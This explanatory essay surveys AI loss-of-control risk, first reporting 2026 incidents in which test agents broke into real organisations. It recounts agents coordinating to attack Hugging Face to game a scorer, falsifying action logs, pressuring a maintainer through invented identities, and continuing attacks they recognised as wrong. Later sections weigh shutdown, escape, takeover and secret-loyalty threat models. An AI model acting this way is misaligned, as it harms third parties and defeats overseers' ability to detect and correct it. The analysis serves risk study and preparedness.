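Hugging Face also used AI to work out what had happened, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards that couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out blocked the work. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This complicates Buterin's argument that defenders will have AI tools as good as the attacker's, because the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards while the defenders had to switch models to get around theirs.

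The agents took passwords and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace passwords and call in outside investigators.

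Hugging Face shut the agents out, but many of them had already stopped running by then. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that a large share of the agents stopped around the start of July 12, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. METR doesn't know why. The agents had also found little that was useful. The episode therefore can't show how well Hugging Face would have defended itself if the whole group had kept going.

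OpenAI was slower to work out what had happened. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later its own monitoring flagged agents that were gaining control of OpenAI's research systems. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords because the attacker had taken them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were probably looking for the same culprit.

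Responders began containment within hours. They stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and cut off most of the research environment's outside connections. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. On July 29 they found another version and shut it down. OpenAI took nine days to find all the models, even though it owned them and controlled the computers they ran on.

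### Why about 700 agents joined in

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

In the test, each agent had to break into a particular program using a particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

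Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out the secret answers that the tests required. But they expected the scorer to also read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them broke into a company to get around this check. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

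The agents' cooperation is harder to dismiss. Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on AI systems taking the same side, which distrust might prevent. At OpenAI the agents organised themselves within days. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it would help the others.

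About 95% of the attackers ran on a single research model, however, and one OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to work with other agents in some situations. The attackers also shared an interest in fooling a scoring program. Some agents tested ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain small falsified entries. In the cases METR saw, their stated reason was always to deceive the scorer, not people. Copies of one model helping each other cheat on a test is weaker evidence than different developers' systems uniting against humanity would be.

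METR's methods limit how much readers can rely on the details. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. They also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of what the company knew and when comes from OpenAI.

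### Victims who didn't know

After OpenAI went public on July 21, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April, while working on exercises that Irregular had built. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

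In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because it shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Across the runs, the model took passwords and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the systems were real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website where programmers get code. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from that system to go further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Mistaken reasoning like this can lead an AI system to do damage even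 without a hostile goal.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and then broke into the third organisation. It stopped by itself after identifying the target as real. Anthropic thinks this might mean newer models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that.

No human defender is known to have stopped any of these three attacks. The website's automatic security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but by then the package had already run elsewhere. Anthropic told the organisations on July 27, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. At least 12 weeks passed before anyone knew about the earliest break-in.

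A fourth case took even longer to find. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August, according to Financial News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Case of 'AI Hacking External Systems'* (2026). OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information. Anthropic had used an AI system for its first search, which missed the case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond these four.

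### A maintainer who refused

AISI let its agents reach the internet while it tested how well several models could solve a hacking challenge. It ran the test 122 times between July 25 and 28. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

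In one of the attempts, agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, software that volunteers often write and anyone may use. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer rejected it.

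This is the only one of these incidents in which an agent's success is known to have depended on persuading a particular person, and that person refused. Unlike the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, a maintainer expects some contributors to send bad code and can reject it without winning an argument. The maintainer didn't need to know that the contributor was an AI system. One refusal is very little evidence, though, and an agent that can invent identities can approach many projects.

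AISI noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its systems on July 28 and began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. But the agents had already been active for up to three days. AISI ended the tests and quarantined the systems involved, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes all the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real harm. AISI had told the agents little about what was off limits. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that their behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

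### Who noticed, and what ended it

| Incident | First to notice | Delay | What ended it | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, with AI | About 2 days | Many agents stopped running, then Hugging Face cut access | Passwords and four code repositories taken, five customer datasets accessed |
| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's own systems, June 26 to July 20 | OpenAI | 1 day to the first alert, 24 days to containment | OpenAI stopped the tests and later the model | Systems that OpenAI had to rebuild |
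| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | A website removed one package, and one model stopped itself | Passwords taken, several hundred database rows exposed, malicious code run on 15 systems |
| Anthropic model at a fourth organisation, January | Anthropic | About 7 months | — | Settings changed, personal information read |
| Agents in AISI's tests, July 25–28 | AISI | Up to 3 days | AISI ended the tests, and the maintainer rejected the code | None known |

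Hugging Face is the only victim known to have discovered a break-in before a developer reported it. The developers found the other break-ins because they had kept complete records of what their agents did. A company attacked by a criminal's agents would have no such records.

### Two readings of the same events

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack on Hugging Face "a major warning shot" that might be the last. People who share her alarm can point out that nobody told the agents to organise, that they got out again a day after OpenAI resumed its tests, and that they attacked a company despite recognising that this was wrong. Some were already learning to falsify records. A more capable group might have hidden its activity so well that nobody found the message board.

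Others emphasise how little the agents were trying to do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic saw no sign in its first three cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked this behaviour. Schneier holds the people who ran the tests responsible for the damage. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab, and asks why OpenAI isn't facing criminal charges.

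The developers now describe the incidents in somewhat more alarmed terms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had reviewed them again and was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

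The calmer reading is right about the agents' aims, but for that reason the incidents provide little evidence about whether an AI that tried to prevail over people would succeed. OpenAI's agents wanted to pass a test, so stopping the test removed their reason to attack. OpenAI could also switch off the computers they ran on. A system that expected people to look for it and had prepared copies elsewhere would be much harder to stop. The claim that people contained the agents once they knew fits what happened on July 20, but OpenAI's staff had known something was wrong on June 27 and again on July 5.

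The evidence for the alarmed reading is stronger on detection. Developers can be slow to notice that their own agents have broken into another company. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face breach to make the connection, and Anthropic took months. Before July, a forecaster could reasonably have assumed that developers would notice quickly. These delays are a reason for forecasters who counted on early warnings to expect those warnings to take longer to reach someone who acts on them.

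### The cases missing from the list

These incidents aren't a fair sample, so nobody can use them to calculate how often AI agents beat human defenders. They leave out successful break-ins that nobody has discovered and failed attempts that nobody thought worth reporting.

Suppose agents make 100 attempts to break into companies. Ordinary security measures block 80 of them, and nobody reports those. The other 20 succeed, and people discover five of them. In this invented example, agents get in 20% of the time, and people discover a quarter of the successful attacks. But the public hears only about the five that were discovered, so a reader might conclude that agents always get in and that people always find out.

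The published figures have both gaps. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cases now known, even though the company had the full records and was looking for such cases. OpenAI says its agents made various other attempts that failed, but gives no total. In one of them, on July 9, network controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet. We know about this block only because the agent then got around it.

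Investigators also count different things. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. These rates don't show whose agents were more dangerous, because AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic believed that its tests had none, and most of Anthropic's runs may never have reached a real system. AISI also included failed attempts, while Anthropic reported only successful ones, a standard by which AISI's total would be zero.

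METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Companies would also have to report how many attempts their defences blocked for anyone to estimate how often agents succeed. They could measure detection more directly by having a team stage intrusions without warning the security staff and recording how many the staff found.

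## Could people stop an AI system that was already acting against them?

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to the company's own agents. They could have stopped the test, but they saw no reason to and let it continue. To stop an AI system that is acting against them, people have to notice it, agree on what they are dealing with, find someone with the authority to act, reach the machines it runs on, and accept the losses from switching those machines off. A delay at any step gives the system more time.

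A delay matters more if the system spreads quickly. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the breach at Hugging Face, and 24 days passed between the agents' takeover of an internal service and the company's final effort to contain them. The table shows how many copies a system that started with ten would have after each delay.

| Copies double every | After 9 days | After 24 days |
|---|---|---|
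| Week | 24 | 108 |
| Three days | 80 | 2,560 |
| Day | 5,120 | 168 million |

A real system would run out of suitable computers long before it reached 168 million copies. Still, responders could recover from a month of confusion if the system spread slowly, but probably not if it spread fast.

### Where each side has the advantage

| Step | What helps people | What helps the AI system |
|---|---|---|
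| Noticing | Records kept by developers and cloud companies | Concealment |
| Agreeing on the cause | Outside investigators, experience of earlier incidents | Ambiguous evidence, plausible human culprits |
| Having authority | Ownership of the machines, emergency powers | Machines with many owners in many countries |
| Reaching the machines | Physical control of power, chips and data centres | Speed and copies |
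| Bearing the cost | Backup systems and manual controls | Society's dependence on the same machines |

People are strongest at the fourth step. They guard the data centres, generate the electricity and make the chips, and no software can restart a server hall after engineers have disconnected its power by hand. But before they can disconnect it, someone must know which hall to disconnect and have permission to do it. An AI system might therefore survive by keeping people arguing about the earlier steps, even if it couldn't defend a single building.

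### Fifty people and a cyberattack

RAND tested how such an argument might go in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of it. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president in a security crisis. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

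In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have occurred around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have established that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide, have begun to take over factories, and don't communicate with anyone.

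All four groups spent much of the first half trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the right response depended on it. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter China from acting against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks, and that help would be hard to get while they were mobilising against China.

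This confusion would help an AI system even if it did not try to frame anyone. The exercise resolved the question more neatly than a real crisis might, because the organisers told participants the answer at the start of the second half.

Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could start these measures without waiting for investigators, but some are expensive, so officials would still want to know how serious the threat was.

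### Acting before anyone is sure

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear, agreed threshold for how serious a loss of control must be to trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate a problem, and governments have no common framework for analysing one. Detection depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Detection is even harder for open models, which people can modify and run without the developer monitoring them.

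An official who has to decide under these conditions could, in principle, compare costs. Let *p* be the probability that a hostile AI system really is behind events, *q* the probability that a shutdown would stop it, *L* the loss it would otherwise cause, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Ordering the shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 billion, the AI system would do $10 trillion of damage, and the shutdown has a 50% chance of working. The official should act once *p* exceeds 1%. If the shutdown has only a 5% chance of working, *p* must exceed 10%. If it also costs $500 billion, it isn't worth ordering even when the official is certain.

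These figures are invented, and anyone who thinks a takeover would be permanent would use a far higher *L*. But the formula helps explain why the AI system's advantages reinforce each other. Concealment keeps *p* low, copies reduce *q*, and dependence raises *C*. Following the formula can also mean acting on small probabilities, which officials rarely do. Few would black out a region's data centres over a 1% suspicion. Such suspicions would be wrong 99 times out of 100, and each false alarm would make the next shutdown much harder to order.

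Even a determined government would need help from companies. Participants in RAND's exercise noted that most of the relevant experts work for private firms, and that the government would rely on the owners of affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. Many of the robots the government wanted to switch off might come from foreign manufacturers.

Laws could settle some of this in advance. Twenty-four US experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, in three rounds during January and February 2025. They had little enthusiasm for most of the measures and became more skeptical with each round. The results suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The experts answered well before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some of their minds.

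### Finding every copy

An AI system could be harder to shut down than people often imagine. Vox explains that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that a system trying to avoid shutdown would copy itself to any other server it could use.

All four groups in RAND's exercise questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown of robots, vehicles and industrial controls. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Some suggested building physical off switches into these machines, while others worried about security and civil rights. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI system had probably got into the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate the shutdown.

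Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous devices themselves, but others feared that crowds would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

The number of machines that could become dangerous is growing. RAND warns in another paper that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It adds that existing safety practices for robots could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

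An AI system could recover from a shutdown that missed a few of its copies. Suppose a system has 10,000 copies and responders delete 99.9% of them. Ten copies remain, and if their number doubles every three days, there will be 10,000 again in about a month. A government that knew what to do next could use that month to fix the weakness that let the system spread, restore machines from clean backups and warn other countries.

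### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, considers what the United States could do if all this had failed. He imagines a rogue AI that has spread or soon will spread around the world, can function without human maintainers, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looks only at measures with global reach that one country could conceivably take alone at short notice.

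The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, so many computers inside data centres might survive, and nobody can find out without trying it. The electricity grid might suffer far more damage, so people could lose the power and communications they needed to fight the AI system while the system recovered from backups or protected machines. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

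A global internet shutdown would be less violent, but it would interrupt banking, emergency services, industrial controls and military operations. It would be very hard to achieve. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and its infrastructure belongs to many companies and states. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and satellites and private connections would carry some traffic if those were cut. At best, a shutdown would stop the AI system from spreading further. People would then have to organise its removal from every infected machine without the internet.

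Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI, some to compete with it for computing power and others to find and delete it. This would do the least damage if it worked, and Vermeer considers it more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built such tools. He adds that tight restrictions might make a tool lose to an opponent that has none, but without them the tool might become a second rogue AI. However, the tool's owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power.

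He concludes that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. Partners who had planned together before the crisis would have better options than one country acting alone, but preventing such a crisis matters more than either kind of response. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such scenarios.

This pessimistic conclusion doesn't cover local measures, such as cutting power to data centres. Vermeer deliberately left them out, and says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where people can identify specific targets. He also assumes that the AI system no longer needs human maintainers. His paper is strong evidence against relying on a drastic last resort, but it doesn't show how often a quick local response would make one unnecessary.

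### Could an AI system kill everyone if people failed?

Vermeer had earlier worked with an engineer and a mathematician on *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from May 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they set out to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team didn't ask whether an AI system would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed, a question few other studies have examined in detail.

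The researchers examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI system to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, some people would probably survive. The warheads couldn't hit everyone or make all farmland radioactive, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

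Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. An AI system would then have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The researchers could neither determine whether extinction by this route was likely nor rule it out.

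Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't drive people extinct, because they could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful, and a few hundred million tons of them could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Someone would have to manufacture the gases on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing in time.

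The original hypothesis therefore didn't survive intact. Vermeer's summary is that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and couldn't happen by accident, but isn't impossible. An AI system would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the goal of causing human extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
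- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers to humanity, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which treats the loss of control as the decisive event. The Observatory argues that an AI system that had taken control would probably keep it, and would then have billions of years to carry out any plan. It wouldn't have to defeat eight billion people who were still free to resist. One reader objected that RAND had chosen to study extinction and had never suggested that a nuclear war would be tolerable.

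Both are right about different questions. RAND's four requirements apply to killing everyone, and a takeover needs fewer of them. A system that meant to rule people would not need the goal of killing them, and it could do without being self-sufficient as long as enough people kept its power stations running. It would still need to control important physical systems and be able to deceive or recruit people. The study is therefore good evidence that some people would probably survive even a terrible attack, but much weaker evidence that they would govern themselves.

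The analysis also covers only known dangers. A forecaster who expects a superintelligence to invent new weapons, as Soares does, has little reason to be reassured by it. But known dangers are the ones governments can reduce now. Vermeer recommends smaller nuclear arsenals, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. All three would also protect people from human attackers.

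### How far to trust a game

The best-known series of games about AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers first developed in 2018. Players lead governments and AI companies through several years of competition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the series' three senior facilitators learned from 43 games over four years.

In these games, trouble usually began long before any AI system turned on people. Rival teams raced each other, which made the situation less stable. They often negotiated international agreements but then struggled to maintain them. Poor cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The players had difficulty with two steps of a response, agreement and authority, while they still controlled all the machines.

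Neither set of games is a sound basis for estimating how often humans would win, because the designers decide how capable the AI is and what it does. In Robot Insurgency, the AI spreads around the world between the two halves of the game, whatever the participants recommend in the first half. It was also still unclear at the end of the four runs whether any response would have worked. Every group faced nearly the same scenario, so their agreement that shutdown would be difficult doesn't amount to four independent findings.

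One stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers have a reason to include catastrophes. The facilitators' impressions may also give too much weight to the most memorable games.

But games can reveal gaps that don't depend on the designers' assumptions about AI. If former senior officials ask for a list of the systems to switch off and nobody at the table knows of one, that is evidence that the government lacks such a list, which would matter just as much if the attackers were human. The same applies to the missing response plan, the shortage of secure communications and the difficulty of planning for both conflict and cooperation with China at once.

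A two-hour meeting can't show exactly how long these gaps would delay a response. Real officials would have large staffs working through the night, but would also have to deal with lawyers, frightened voters and companies protecting their business. Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with changes, such as giving participants better-protected infrastructure or a way to identify the attacker quickly. If some groups had these advantages and others didn't, RAND could compare their decisions and learn which preparations saved the most time.

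### What to prepare

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on the signs of it. They say developers should have clear procedures for escalating an alarm and practise them regularly. They also say governments should consider mandatory reporting of serious incidents by companies, protections for employees who raise concerns, and tracking of large computing resources. Participants in RAND's exercise asked for secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

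Some researchers hope to make infrastructure hard for even a superintelligence to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about designing practical safeguards of this kind. Unlike solving the alignment problem, safeguards that worked would also protect people from a company or state that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. But they would have to withstand an attacker more capable than the people who designed them. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail once an AI system has gained significant control over resources.

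Less ambitious preparations can be useful even if they wouldn't stop a superintelligence. With *L* at $10 trillion and a 50% chance of success, a $500 billion shutdown is worth ordering only if officials think the threat is at least 10% likely to be real. If hospitals, banks and water companies had practised working without their networks, and this cut the cost of a shutdown to $100 billion, the threshold would fall to 2%. Officials could then act on weaker evidence, and probably earlier, while the AI system was still running on machines that people could find.

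## Could human resistance lose its force without a fight?

As hospitals, banks and water companies come to rely on AI, shutting it down becomes more disruptive. These organisations may also need fewer people, and a strike does little harm if software can do the strikers' work. Citizens could lose leverage over governments too, because governments make concessions partly to keep the cooperation of taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems filled those roles, people could still protest and vote, but rulers would lose less by ignoring them.

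Researchers have described two ways human resistance could lose its force without a fight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence to AI systems and to institutions that no longer need people. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a few people could seize a country because AI had replaced everyone who might have refused to help them. A coup would leave an identifiable ruler, whereas after gradual disempowerment even presidents and company owners might have little say.

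### An economy that doesn't need workers

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human work and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason more important and easier to overlook, because every economy so far has needed people.

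Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies sell what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do the complex tasks too, workers lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce.

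People could lose the power to resist AI even if no company intends it. A firm that has people make its decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster. Employers can copy an AI system in minutes but need years to train a person, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for the AI. Students also stop learning, and employers stop teaching, the skills they expect AI to take over, so human workers become less capable even before it does.

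Workers might not see the danger while they could still bargain. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This is likely because people who do the remaining tasks become more valuable as the automated work around them gets cheaper, until too few of those tasks are left. Workers would then have the least reason to strike while their wages were rising, which is also when a strike would do the most damage.

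### Would owning the machines be enough?

AI systems are property, and their owners keep the profits from their work. If people kept their shares in companies and the law barred AI systems from owning anything, humans might stay in charge of an economy in which they did no work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people comfortable. They call the result relative disempowerment, because people would be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy.

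Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and spend most of their returns, so that their wealth grows by 3% a year. Companies run by AI, with no human shareholders, own the other 1%, reinvest everything and grow by 15% a year. After 42 years, people are about three and a half times as rich as before, but they own slightly less than half of all wealth. Kulveit and colleagues also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

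These growth rates are invented, and the example works only if some wealth leaves human ownership. A law against ownerless companies would prevent that as long as states enforced it. Kulveit and colleagues propose restrictions on AI ownership but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries that keep the rule may fall behind those that don't.

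They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, yet still lost power to entrepreneurs. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the entrepreneurs were people who could own property and demand political rights, and AI systems will have such rights only if someone grants them. But shareholders could keep legal ownership of a company and still lose control of it, if they can't follow what its AI manager is doing and have no human manager to replace it with.

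### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as competing to spread from person to person. Some spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do.

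That limit would weaken if AI systems produced, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch. In one small case, which did little harm, a pattern of behaviour spread from one company's AI to another's partly through published text. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Some users could then get an unrelated model, Llama 3.1 405B, to behave like Sydney with a few lines of text.

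Resistance depends on culture because people have to recognise a shared grievance and trust each other before they act. People who got their news, advice and companionship from AI might find both harder, and might also come to like relying on it. Societies develop defences against new kinds of manipulation, as they slowly did against spam, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will produce new kinds faster than people can learn to recognise them.

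The 2026 persuasion experiments provide some evidence against the most extreme version of this worry, since the effect of a single conversation with AI mostly faded within months. But an AI companion that someone talks to every day could keep renewing its influence.

### A state that doesn't need citizens

Rulers have often extended rights to people whose help they needed. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed within two generations. They contrast this with rentier states, which are funded by income from sources such as oil. Such a government needs little tax from its citizens and can use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might have equally little reason to listen to voters.

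Norway is a counterexample, since it found large oil reserves and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when the oil arrived, which suggests that countries could protect themselves by settling early who controls AI revenue. But Norway's government still relied on Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army, a constraint that a heavily automated state would also lack.

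Governments have their own reasons to automate. They fear falling behind rival states, and AI can process cases faster and more consistently than officials. AI officials also wouldn't build a personal following or object to an order on principle, which would appeal to rulers but worry other people. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a country that still holds elections, but where politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might have less crime and better services but very little influence through their votes.

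### Why one loss makes the next more likely

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to repair another, such as getting the state to protect people from the market, can backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages. But citizens who once funded the state now depend on it for money, which gives the state more leverage over them.

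A government that protects people from manipulative AI content needs power over what they may see, which it could also use against its critics. Voters could demand more direct democracy to restrain the government, but that would give more control over the state to anyone who can manipulate public opinion. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising.

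Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. The example also gives some reason for hope, because many governments eventually restricted smoking after doctors, courts and voters turned against the industry. But that correction took decades, and one that slow is useful only if the people who make it still have influence by then.

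In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement, and it is far above the survey medians for AI catastrophe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection is fair, because a war, a financial crisis or a chip shortage could halt automation while people still held most of the important jobs. A later interruption would help less, because employers might by then have stopped training people for the work AI had been doing, and the country would need its AI systems back as soon as possible.

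### When soldiers refuse

In March 1917, strikes closed most factories in Petrograd, then Russia's capital. Soldiers fired on the crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning, men from one of the regiments involved refused to shoot again, and much of the garrison soon joined them. The tsar abdicated three days later. Large nonviolent movements have often won by leading soldiers to refuse orders in this way.

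Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check in established democracies as well as dictatorships. They describe three routes:

- A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person.
- The head of an AI company, or someone inside it, builds in a secret loyalty. The systems pass every security test, the army deploys them, and they later obey the person who planted it.
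- A few people in a company or government get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and use it to gain power before anyone else can respond.

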